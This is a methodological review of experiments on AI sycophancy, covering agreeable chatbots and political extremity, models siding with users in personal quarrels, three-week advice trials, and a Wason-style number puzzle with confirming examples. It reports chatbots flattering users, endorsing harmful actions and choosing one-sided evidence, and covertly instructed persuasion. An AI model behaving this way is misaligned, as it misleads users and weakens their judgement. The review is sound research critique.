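The unmodified chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, read the study as finding no effect of standard models. That is a fair summary of the tests, but they could easily have missed a small effect. The first experiment had about 270 people per group. If extremity scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.8 before and after the chat, an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of one point about three times in four.

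Unmodified chatbots may also be at their least agreeable in short chats with people they have no history with. Researchers at Penn State had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that context from these conversations made four of five language models more agreeable. The experiments show that a chatbot can make people's political views more extreme if someone instructs it to agree with them. They do not establish whether the chatbots most people use have this effect.

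People also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits, such as intelligence and empathy, after talking to the agreeable chatbot. Of the three outcomes, this is the closest to a measure of error. A short chat cannot make anyone more intelligent, and a group of ordinary people should on average rate themselves as average. If they already rate themselves higher than that, any further rise makes their ratings less accurate. The argument is weaker if people who take online surveys really are above average on some of these traits, and nobody tested the participants' intelligence or empathy.

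### Ceilings and guesses

On a divisive issue such as gun control, many people probably start near one end of the scale and have little room to become more extreme, which is called a ceiling effect. If a chatbot would push everyone outwards by 5 points but four in ten people are already at the end, the average rises by only 3. The disagreeable chatbot doesn't meet this limit because it pushes people inwards, so the two effects of 2.68 and 2.28 may not be a fair comparison of the chatbots' influence. Recruiting people with moderate views and reporting results separately by starting position would both help.

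Ceilings also compress ratings of how likely a factual claim is to be true. A four-point rise from 50% to 54% multiplies the odds by less than 1.2, while a four-point rise from 95% to 99% multiplies them by more than 5.

Demand effects are harder to remove. These occur when participants guess what a study is looking for and adjust their answers, usually to be helpful but sometimes out of defiance. Someone who gives their opinion on gun control, hears a chatbot praise it, and then sees the same question again can make a good guess at the study's purpose. People with the agreeable chatbot might guess that the researchers expect firmer views, and people with the disagreeable one might guess that they expect softer views. If both groups answered accordingly, the results would match the pattern that Rathje and colleagues found, even if nobody's opinion had changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent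 this, because the clues come from the conversations themselves.

Other experiments confirm that people's answers depend on what they have heard about the chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Its instructions were the same for everyone, but it persuaded people less if researchers had warned them that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warnings may have led people to discount the arguments, or merely to avoid admitting that the arguments had worked. A rating taken straight after the chat cannot show which happened.

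Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or hide the key question among unrelated ones. A better check is to ask the key question again weeks later in what looks like a separate survey, when participants have less reason to please anyone.

### Movement without a benchmark

Even perfectly honest ratings of extremity or certainty can show only that a person's views changed, not whether they moved towards or away from the truth, or whether the evidence justified the change. For example, earlier experiments on conspiracy theories used the same kind of scale to record what almost everyone would call an improvement.

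In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory described it in their own words and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using evidence specific to what they had written. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later, while a control group that discussed an unrelated topic barely changed. The fall is an improvement only because we know from other sources that the theories are mostly false. Ratings would also have fallen if the chatbot had talked people out of believing in MKUltra, a real CIA programme of experiments with drugs. The researchers therefore also had a professional fact-checker examine 128 of the chatbot's claims, and 99.2% were true.

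Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tried a gentler method, a "street epistemologist" chatbot that encouraged believers to reflect on their uncertainties. The believers' conviction weakened, but so did the conviction of people who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot. Reflection alone might therefore explain some of the change in the political experiments, where the control group talked about pets. Adding a group who spent the same few minutes writing down their thoughts on gun control would show how much of the change to attribute to the chatbot.

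Later work suggests that chatbots can cause lasting changes even when they aren't correcting a false belief. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short chats shifted moral judgements in an experiment with 53 people. Persistence makes a demand effect less likely, but it doesn't show whether the change was for the better. The two-month result for conspiracy theories also doesn't show how long a shift of 2.68 points on gun control would last.

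Researchers cannot score a rise in certainty about abortion as overconfidence, because nobody can mark a position on it as correct. Issues with a factual core are easier to score. The experiment on perceived bias used economic questions on which participants disagreed with most academic economists, so that a shift towards the economists' view could count as an improvement, provided one trusts their consensus.

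In the third political experiment, Iyer reports, people became more extreme with the agreeable chatbot than with the disagreeable one when the chatbots supplied facts, but there was no difference when they did not. Validation made the chats more enjoyable, while one-sided facts accounted for the changes in attitude. This makes the missing benchmark a bigger problem, because people ought to change their minds when they learn relevant facts.

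Whether people change their political attitudes too much after talking to an agreeable chatbot depends on how they allow for its selection of facts. Suppose six equally strong facts bear on whether a gun law reduced deaths, three on each side, and each doubles the odds in favour of its side. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all six should stay at 50%. If a chatbot gives her only the three that support her view, and she treats them as a fair sample, she multiplies her odds by eight and ends at 89%. If she knows that it would have found three supporting facts whatever she believed, she should hardly move. An attitude scale would record the rise to 89% but not whether she had any reason to suspect the selection.

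### Did participants meet more sycophancy?

When a trial finds no difference between an agreeable chatbot and another one, the agreement may have had no effect, or the two chatbots may have behaved much alike. To distinguish these cases, researchers use a manipulation check, a measure of whether the groups really received different treatment. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed one for conversations that have no right answer. Raters read a conversation and score the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, which cover three facets:

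- uncritical agreement, which means supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions
- obsequiousness, which means excessive flattery and eagerness to please
- excitement, which means enthusiasm about the conversation and the user

In a study with 291 raters, raters gave chatbots instructed to flatter and agree an average score of 4.09, and chatbots instructed to challenge the user 2.70. The difference was 2.32 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. The difference was 2.17 for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness, but only 0.46 for excitement. A second study with new conversations and 295 raters found a smaller overall difference of 1.57.

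These figures measure the chatbots' behaviour, not their effect on users. A chatbot can score over two standard deviations higher on sycophancy and still change beliefs by only a few points, so the scale is at best a surrogate outcome for belief change. The instructions also pushed the two sets of chatbots in opposite directions, so a large difference is unsurprising. Distinguishing two commercial chatbots with no special instructions would be a harder test of the scale.

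The scale has a more specific gap for studies of political attitudes. None of its eight statements covers whether the chatbot gave facts on only one side, which is what made views more extreme in the third experiment. A polite, restrained chatbot that quoted only favourable statistics might score low on obsequiousness and excitement but still change more minds than an effusive one. Trials could also count the facts for and against the user's view in each transcript. Language models could probably help with the counting. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and all three clearly separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones.

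Asking participants whether their chatbot was biased may not reveal whether it was, because people seem to judge a chatbot's fairness partly by whether it agrees with them. Participants in the political experiments saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, a PsyPost article on an experiment with personal advice, reports that people often called flattering chatbots fair and honest. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the flattery also left them more convinced that they were in the right.

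People's ratings of how likeable or convincing a chatbot was are also unreliable evidence of whether it influenced them. The 53 people in the experiment on moral values rated the chatbot that shifted their judgements about as likeable and convincing as the control chatbot. Rehani and colleagues, who used raters to read other people's conversations, suspect that people are less likely to notice sycophancy when it is directed at them, and may take agreement as a sign that they made a good point.

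## Personal conflicts and relationships: from one conversation to three weeks

People also ask chatbots to judge their quarrels, and the answer may affect whether they apologise to a friend or end the friendship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such support affects people's judgement. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

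### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave the models three collections of text and counted the replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the replies that took a clear stance, compared with 39% for human advisers. The second collection was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged that every one of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in the third collection, 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal behaviour. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people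 did.

The gap is smaller when all replies are counted. The researchers set aside replies that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, because human annotators could not label these reliably. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full counts. GPT-4o took a clear stance in 632 of its 2,981 replies to advice requests and endorsed the user in 577 of them. That is 91% of its clear replies but 19% of all its replies, and the human rate across all replies is 12%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose top comment went against the poster. A second group of readers would probably have defended some of these posters.

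*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to the journal from Shaoshuai Meng, who objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other, since people flatter too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and her co-authors accept that no single human baseline is right, because users treat the same chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because people often expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers. Friends might well side with the user more often than strangers do, but nobody yet knows by how much. These rates also describe only the chatbots' behaviour, not its effect on users.

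### Feeling in the right and willingness to repair

In two of the experiments, participants read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as one of the people in it. The four stories came from Reddit posts. In each case, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended them. In one, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a reply that took the man's side or one that told him he was in the wrong. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story and answered questions.

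Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate how right or wrong their behaviour was from 1 to 7. Participants also rated three statements about repair: "I should apologize for what happened", "I should do something after this incident to make it better", and one about changing certain aspects of oneself to prevent a repeat. The researchers averaged these three ratings to measure willingness to repair.

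In the third experiment, participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who had not experienced anything "very similar" to one of four examples, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party. The final sample was 800 people. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were polite, and both were told not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

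The table shows the average rating after a supportive reply or chat minus the average after a critical one, in points on the 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Stories, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

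Cheng and colleagues also express the differences in the "in the right" column as increases of 62%, 43% and 25%. These percentages depend on where the scale starts. In the live chats, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, a 25% difference. If the same scale had run from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 3.2 and 4.2, a difference of about 33%.

The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for stories, perhaps because readers of a short story have little to go on except the reply, while people who lived through a quarrel know much more about it and may have already made up their minds. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed either outcome. The supportive replies had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective, an impression that the wording of real chatbots may encourage. In an example from Stanford, a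 user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, but participants were writing to characters in a story, so apologising had no real consequences for them.

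### What the comparison leaves out

These experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, and the live-chat participants rated themselves only after the conversation, so we can't tell how much of the one-point gap each chatbot caused. If people would have rated themselves 4.2 without any chat, the supportive chatbot caused the whole gap by raising ratings, and if they would have rated themselves 5.2, the critical chatbot caused it by lowering them. More likely, each chatbot caused part of the gap, as in the experiments on political attitudes.

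The researchers report that when they tried neutral replies, people often interpreted them as approval. This makes a neutral chatbot an uncertain baseline, but a study could still use a no-chat control, in which people would describe their conflict and then rate themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the supportive version is the more realistic one. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both endorsed users at rates close to the supportive chatbot's. If ordinary chatbots behave like this, the supportive group had a fairly typical experience, while the critical group had an unusual one. However, the experimental chatbot had already taken a side in the conversations these models continued, and its earlier replies may have influenced theirs.

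### Judging a quarrel without an answer key

Feeling more in the right is a distortion only if it goes beyond what the evidence warrants. For the stories, the Reddit verdict provides a rough standard for judging this. The real conflicts have no such standard, and the researchers deliberately limited them to low-stakes disputes where a reasonable person could support either side. The earlier version of the paper describes the user as wrong by consensus in both kinds of conflict, but this is true only of the stories.

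Random assignment helps detect distortion even when no one knows who was right in a quarrel. The researchers fixed each chatbot's verdict before it received any details of the quarrel, so the verdict contained no information about who was right. The two groups presumably had equally good cases on average, yet their average judgments of their own conduct ended up a point apart. If they also had the same evidence, at least one group misjudged its conduct.

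This argument's weakness is that the two chatbots did not present quite the same evidence. The critical chatbot brought up the other person's perspective far more often than the supportive one, which did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. A woman who hears a good point about her sister's feelings has a new reason to change her mind. So some of the gap may be warranted, and researchers need an outside standard to determine how much.

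One option is to have each participant write an account of the quarrel before the chat, and to have a panel of strangers rate from 1 to 7 how right that person was. Researchers could see whether the chat moved participants towards the panel's average or away from it. But the panel would know only one side of the quarrel and would judge it by their own norms. Cheng and colleagues warn that the Reddit verdicts may reflect the biases of one community. A panel would also split over the ambiguous quarrels that make the best test cases, and an average of 4 from a divided panel doesn't show that a person who answers 6 is being unreasonable.

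The other party can supply the missing facts. Suppose two sisters have fallen out, nobody else is to blame, and each estimates her own share of the fault. If one says 30% and the other 20%, half the blame is unclaimed, so at least one of them is underestimating her share. If the first sister then talks to a chatbot and lowers her estimate to 15%, the unclaimed share grows from 50% to 65%. We can't tell from the total which sister is wrong, and the other party is no more impartial than the user. Such a study would also miss people who have cut off contact, who probably include the most serious cases. Where one person has abused the other, asking the abuser for an account could be dangerous and misleading.

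Researchers could also test whether the user can state the other side's case. After the chat, the first sister would write the best argument for the second sister's position, and the second sister would score how fairly it represents her. This comes closest to measuring self-correction, because someone who doesn't know the objection can hardly give it any weight. Researchers also wouldn't have to decide who won the argument. But a person might describe her sister's view perfectly and still be far too sure that it is mistaken. Good writers would also score higher, so participants would need to take the test both before and after the chat.

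Willingness to apologise is a poor substitute for any of these. People often apologise to keep the peace when they have done nothing wrong, and someone who stops apologising to a bully may be seeing the situation more clearly. An outside panel is probably the most practical choice for a large experiment. In a smaller group whose opponents agree to take part, testing people on the other side's case would show whether they had only become more confident or had also lost sight of the objections.

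### Three weeks of advice

Participants in the live-chat experiment said they were more likely to use the supportive chatbot again than the critical one. If people return to such chatbots, the effect of repeated conversations matters more than the effect of one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, including a three-week trial. They mainly studied users' close relationships, but some of their measures concern beliefs.

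The main comparison was a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote a reply without being told whose side to take, and was then told to remove any language that validated the user. This comparison made it possible to separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism.

Some effects appeared after one conversation. In a study of 391 people, those who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than the neutral one for emotional support, boosting their self-esteem and giving them certainty about what to do next. In another study, of 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations).

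An additional study of 1,099 people examined conflicts directly. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This fits the idea that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot. It doesn't settle the question, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling that you are in the right.

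For the three-week trial, the researchers recruited 1,400 Americans who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- a sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's views and reasoning
- a neutral chatbot, which gave several perspectives without taking sides
- a challenging chatbot, which questioned the user's views
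- a control group with no chatbot

People in the chatbot groups had 12 sessions, four a week, of 7 to 20 conversational turns each. They chose from 16 topics, all about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The control group completed only the first and last surveys.

People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after every session, only how well people felt the chatbot understood them increased over the three weeks. It increased in both groups, but faster in the sycophantic group. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 points, compared with 5.70 in the neutral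 group), although they spent no less time with other people.

The results closest to belief distortion showed no effect. People in the sycophantic group felt more certain of their perspectives than people in the challenging group, but not significantly more than people in the neutral group, and certainty did not rise over time. Intellectual humility, a willingness to accept that one may be wrong, was almost identical in the sycophantic and neutral groups at the end. With about 340 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. The sycophantic group also did not rate themselves significantly further above average, unlike people in the political experiments, who did so after one conversation.

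These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't test the drift that psychiatrists describe, in which someone rehearses the same idea with a chatbot for weeks. Participants chose a topic for each session, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The certainty ratings were therefore about whatever problem came up that day, and couldn't show whether a particular belief hardened over time. The measure of intellectual humility was also a survey, with the same weakness as the Beck scale.

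### What a trial lasting weeks needs

To measure change, a trial of repeated use needs a baseline survey that asks the same question as the later surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues had one for humility but not for the preference between chatbots and people. Their first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's assigned chatbot. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the surveys can't show how much each person's preference changed from the baseline. The evidence is of a difference between groups that was present from early on, although the abstract's statement that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from sycophantic AI as from people close to them suggests a gradual change.

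Telling an immediate effect from a cumulative one requires several measurements during the trial. If the researchers had asked about preferences only at the end, they might have attributed the 0.37-point difference to three weeks of use. They measured humility only at the beginning and end, so they would have missed any first-week dip that later disappeared. The control group had no weekly surveys, so the trial can't show how any of the weekly measures would have changed without a chatbot.

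Dropout can make a chatbot appear to have an effect when it has none. In a hypothetical study, two groups of 100 people use different chatbots, one of which challenges users' views, but neither chatbot influences anyone. In each group, 20 stubborn people are 90% sure of their views and the other 80 are 60% sure, so the average is 66%. If the stubborn people find the challenging chatbot irritating and leave, while everyone in the other group stays, the challenged group's average falls to 60%. Comparing only the people who finished would then make it look as if the challenging chatbot had lowered certainty by six points.

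The usual protection is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, however little they used the chatbot. It works best when researchers persuade people who stop chatting to complete the final survey. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the control group did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues followed intention-to-treat principles and used a statistical method that draws on all the answers each person gave. The method assumes that people with missing answers would have responded like otherwise similar people who stayed. That assumption would fail if, for example, people left because the chatbot had changed them in a way that the earlier surveys did not record.

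They found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the test statistic they report fits a comparison of only three groups, presumably the three with chatbots. The result therefore does not rule out a difference in dropout between those groups and the control group, which had far less to do and so less reason to leave.

The last requirement is a follow-up after people stop using the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report none, so it isn't clear whether the lower satisfaction with other people would last for months or disappear within days. A follow-up would also help distinguish a changed belief from a passing mood after a pleasant chat.

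### Beliefs in other trials lasting weeks

Most other randomised trials of this length have also concentrated on feelings and relationships. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers studied whether they would rather take personal issues to AI or to a person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to word games, a useful control because they also take up time and attention every day. The researchers contacted participants again four weeks after the trial to find out whether they were still using the chatbot or playing the games, but did not ask what they believed.

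Political persuasion researchers have measured attitudes over a similar period. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), whose title states its main finding, also describes a pilot in which 4,423 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions that applied whenever social media came up. The chatbot argued to some people that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. While the instructions were active, attitudes differed between the groups by 0.17 standard deviations. Follow-up surveys showed that the difference shrank after the researchers removed the instructions, to 0.10 after about three weeks and 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, after nine weeks.

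Researchers have also followed up with people after a single conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on British adults' opinions remained after a month. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) resurveyed 521 of 554 participants two weeks later, so dropout can be low when a study asks little of people. These follow-ups measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but not whether further conversations would add to it.

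The social media pilot came closest to measuring a belief against a fact. One of its five questions was whether scientists consider social media harmful, which researchers can check against what scientists say. Several weeks after the instructions were removed, people who had received the one-sided arguments still agreed with this slightly less than the others did (about 0.1 standard deviations). But the question measured only agreement, so the result can't show whether anyone had become surer than they should be.

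## The number-rule experiment: confidence that rises without discovery

Overconfidence is easier to detect when researchers know the right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people from Prolific to solve a number puzzle with a chatbot. They recorded whether each person found the answer and how that person's confidence changed. Participants had no long-held opinions about the puzzle, so they all started from the same small piece of evidence.

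### Wason's puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers had to be in increasing order.

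Only six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two. A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and learn each time that the numbers fitted the rule. Each answer seems to support the idea, but any increasing numbers would have received the same answer. Trying 3, 9, 40 would have exposed the mistake. On average, students who were right first time tried eight sets before announcing a rule, while those who were wrong tried fewer than four.

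In more than half of the cases where Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason thus observed weak self-correction directly, without a questionnaire.

Looking for examples that fit one's guess can be useful. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) points out that such an example can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Someone who guesses "even numbers" when the rule is "numbers that go up by two" will soon try something like 4, 10, 2 and learn that it doesn't fit the rule. According to *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on similar games, trying examples that don't fit the guess is the single best strategy only when the guess is narrower than the true rule. Wason designed his puzzle so that people's guesses would be narrower than the rule.

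### Five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supply the examples. Participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They then saw only two more sets of numbers, guessing and rating again after each.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot:

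- a confirming version, which gave examples that fitted both the person's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2"
- a disconfirming version, which gave examples that fitted the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14
- a random version, which took examples from a fixed list of random even numbers and ignored the guess
- a default version, with no instructions about how to choose examples
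- an agreeable version, with instructions to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically but none about choosing examples

A final guess counted as correct only if it named even numbers and nothing else, so "even numbers increasing by 2" was wrong. The change in confidence was the third rating minus the first. People rated whatever rule they had in mind at the time, so if someone changed their guess, the subtraction compares confidence in two different rules.

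### How chosen examples mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths predicted the results from Bayes' rule, without assuming that the user is biased or careless. In their notation, p(*h* | *d*₀) is the probability that a user gives to a hypothesis *h* after seeing the first data, *d*₀.

1. The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*. Batista and Griffiths assume that users name hypotheses in proportion to their belief, so someone who is 60% sure of a rule names it 60% of the time.
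2. An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws the next example, *d*₁, from the true process. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from p(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true.
3. The user assumes that the chatbot is unbiased. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in *h* is p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀), divided by the sum of the same product over all hypotheses.
4. To get the average belief of many users, we weight each possible new belief by how often the example behind it comes up. With a sycophantic chatbot, *d*₁ comes up with a probability equal to the sum of p(*d*₁ | *h*\*) × p(*h*\* | *d*₀) over all hypotheses that users might name. This is the sum that we divided by in step 3, so the two cancel.
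5. What remains is p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀), added up over all possible examples. The probabilities of all the examples under *h* add up to 1, which leaves p(*h* | *d*₀), the belief that users started with.

The average therefore stays the same no matter how many rounds follow. With an unbiased chatbot, the true rule determines how often each example comes up, so over many examples users converge on that rule, provided it is among the hypotheses they consider.

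A made-up example with two possible rules shows what happens to individual users. The narrow rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the broad rule, which is true, is "any even numbers". Suppose one in five examples of the broad rule happens to go up by two. A hundred users start out 60% sure of the narrow rule, so 60 of them tell the chatbot the narrow rule and 40 tell it the broad one.

The sycophantic chatbot gives each of the 60 an example that goes up by two. It gives each of the other 40 an example of the broad rule, and 8 of these go up by two while 32 don't. An example that doesn't go up by two rules out the narrow rule. One that does is five times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the odds in favor of the narrow rule move from 60:40 to 300:40, a probability of 88%.

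| | Sycophantic chatbot | Unbiased chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose example goes up by two | 68 | 20 |
| Their belief in the narrow rule afterwards | 88% | 88% |
| Users whose example does not | 32 | 80 |
| Their belief in the narrow rule afterwards | 0% | 0% |
| Average belief in the narrow rule | 60% | 18% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, average belief in the false rule is still 60%, but among the 60 users who named that rule, each user's belief has risen from 60% to 88%. If they name it again and get another matching example, their belief rises to 97%, and after a third it exceeds 99%. Individuals' political attitudes can also change a lot without changing the average.

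The average stays the same only because users name hypotheses in proportion to their belief. If everyone instead named the rule they thought more likely, all 100 would name the narrow rule and see an example that goes up by two. The average would rise to 88%, further from the truth. Many real people probably do name the rule they think more likely, so the derivation may understate the harm.

As in the earlier gun-law example, the users' only mistake is treating evidence that the chatbot chose to suit them as a fair sample.

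### Discovery and confidence

The experiment's results broadly match the prediction.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | no figure given |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths plot the change in confidence for the agreeable chatbot without giving the number. The confirming chatbot produced the largest rise of the five. The most telling comparison for belief distortion is among the people who failed to find the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one.

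The paper gives changes in confidence but not starting levels. The changes still allow a rough estimate of overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of people who are right. Confidence can't go below zero, so the random group must have averaged at least about 57 at the start to fall by 56.8. Everyone saw the same numbers before the first rating, so the other groups probably started at similar levels. The confirming group would then have ended at about 66 or higher with only 8.4% right, making it overconfident by at least about 58 points. The random group can't have started much above 90, or the confirming group would have had no room to rise by 9.5. The random group therefore ended at about 34 or lower with 29.5% right, so it was at most slightly overconfident.

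On these figures, most of the confirming group's overconfidence was probably there before the chatbot supplied any examples, because people who had seen only 2-4-6 were already far too sure of their first guess. The confirming chatbot added about 10 points, but it had a larger effect by withholding the examples that would have corrected them.

A low discovery rate doesn't show that people reasoned badly, because discovery depends on the evidence the chatbot provides as well as on how people use it. Someone who has seen 2-4-6, 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 and answers "even numbers that go up by two" has given a sensible answer, but the researchers count it as wrong.

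A fall in confidence isn't always an improvement, either. If the 29.5% of the random group who found the rule had stayed as confident as they were at the start, everyone else's confidence would have had to fall by about 81 points, which is possible only if it began above 80 and ended near zero. More likely, some people found the right rule but were less sure of it than of their first, wrong one. Reporting final confidence separately for people who were right and wrong would show whether this happened.

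### How firm the results are

The abstract reports that unbiased examples made discovery five times as likely. This figure comes from an exploratory comparison of the random chatbot with the default one. Random examples are unusually informative in this puzzle because a single set like 18-4-10 eliminates almost every narrow rule. The disconfirming chatbot's 2-8-14 eliminates "increases by 2" but leaves "goes up in equal steps" and "even numbers in increasing order". This advantage may explain a large part of the fivefold gap, which would probably be different with another rule.

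The preregistered comparison between confirming and disconfirming examples found no statistically significant difference in how often people discovered the rule (8.4% against 14.1%, p = 0.14). People using the default chatbot discovered it significantly less often than those given disconfirming examples, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Each group had about 100 people, of whom roughly 6 discovered the rule in the default group, 9 in the confirming group and 14 in the disconfirming group. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged which guesses were correct, and a handful of misjudged answers could change the outcome of either comparison. The confidence results are much stronger, with a difference of 30 points, or about one standard deviation, between the confirming and disconfirming groups.

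Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. This conclusion depends on how large a difference they treated as negligible, and their margins were wide. For discovery they allowed 11.9 percentage points, so a chatbot with a discovery rate of 17%, nearly three times that of the default version, could still have counted as equivalent to it. For confidence they allowed 11.3 points, more than the whole rise in the confirming group. The results are consistent with ordinary GPT-5.1 behaving like a confirming chatbot, but they don't rule out a considerable difference.

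Batista and Griffiths infer this behaviour from the participants' results. Counting how many of the default chatbot's examples fitted the person's guess would be a more direct check. Even if most did, flattery may not be the reason. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may treat a request for help as a request for verification. Another possibility is that language models favour confirming examples when they solve such puzzles themselves, a tendency that *Failing to Falsify* measures and tries to reduce.

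Twice as many people found the rule with the agreeable chatbot as with the default version, which is some evidence against flattery as the cause. The difference is about six people and could be chance, but it is consistent with the third political experiment, in which one-sided facts changed attitudes and validation alone did not.

Dropout left the final rating missing for 16.1% of people in the random group but only 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because examples that keep contradicting one's guess are frustrating. This difference is unlikely to explain the main results. Even if no one in the random group with a missing rating had changed their confidence, the group's average fall would still be about 48 points. If everyone in that group who gave no final guess had been wrong, its discovery rate would be about 25%.

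The experiment had no control group without a chatbot. This matters most for the default version's 5.4-point rise in confidence, because people might become slightly surer just by stating a guess three times. The comparisons between chatbots don't have this problem.

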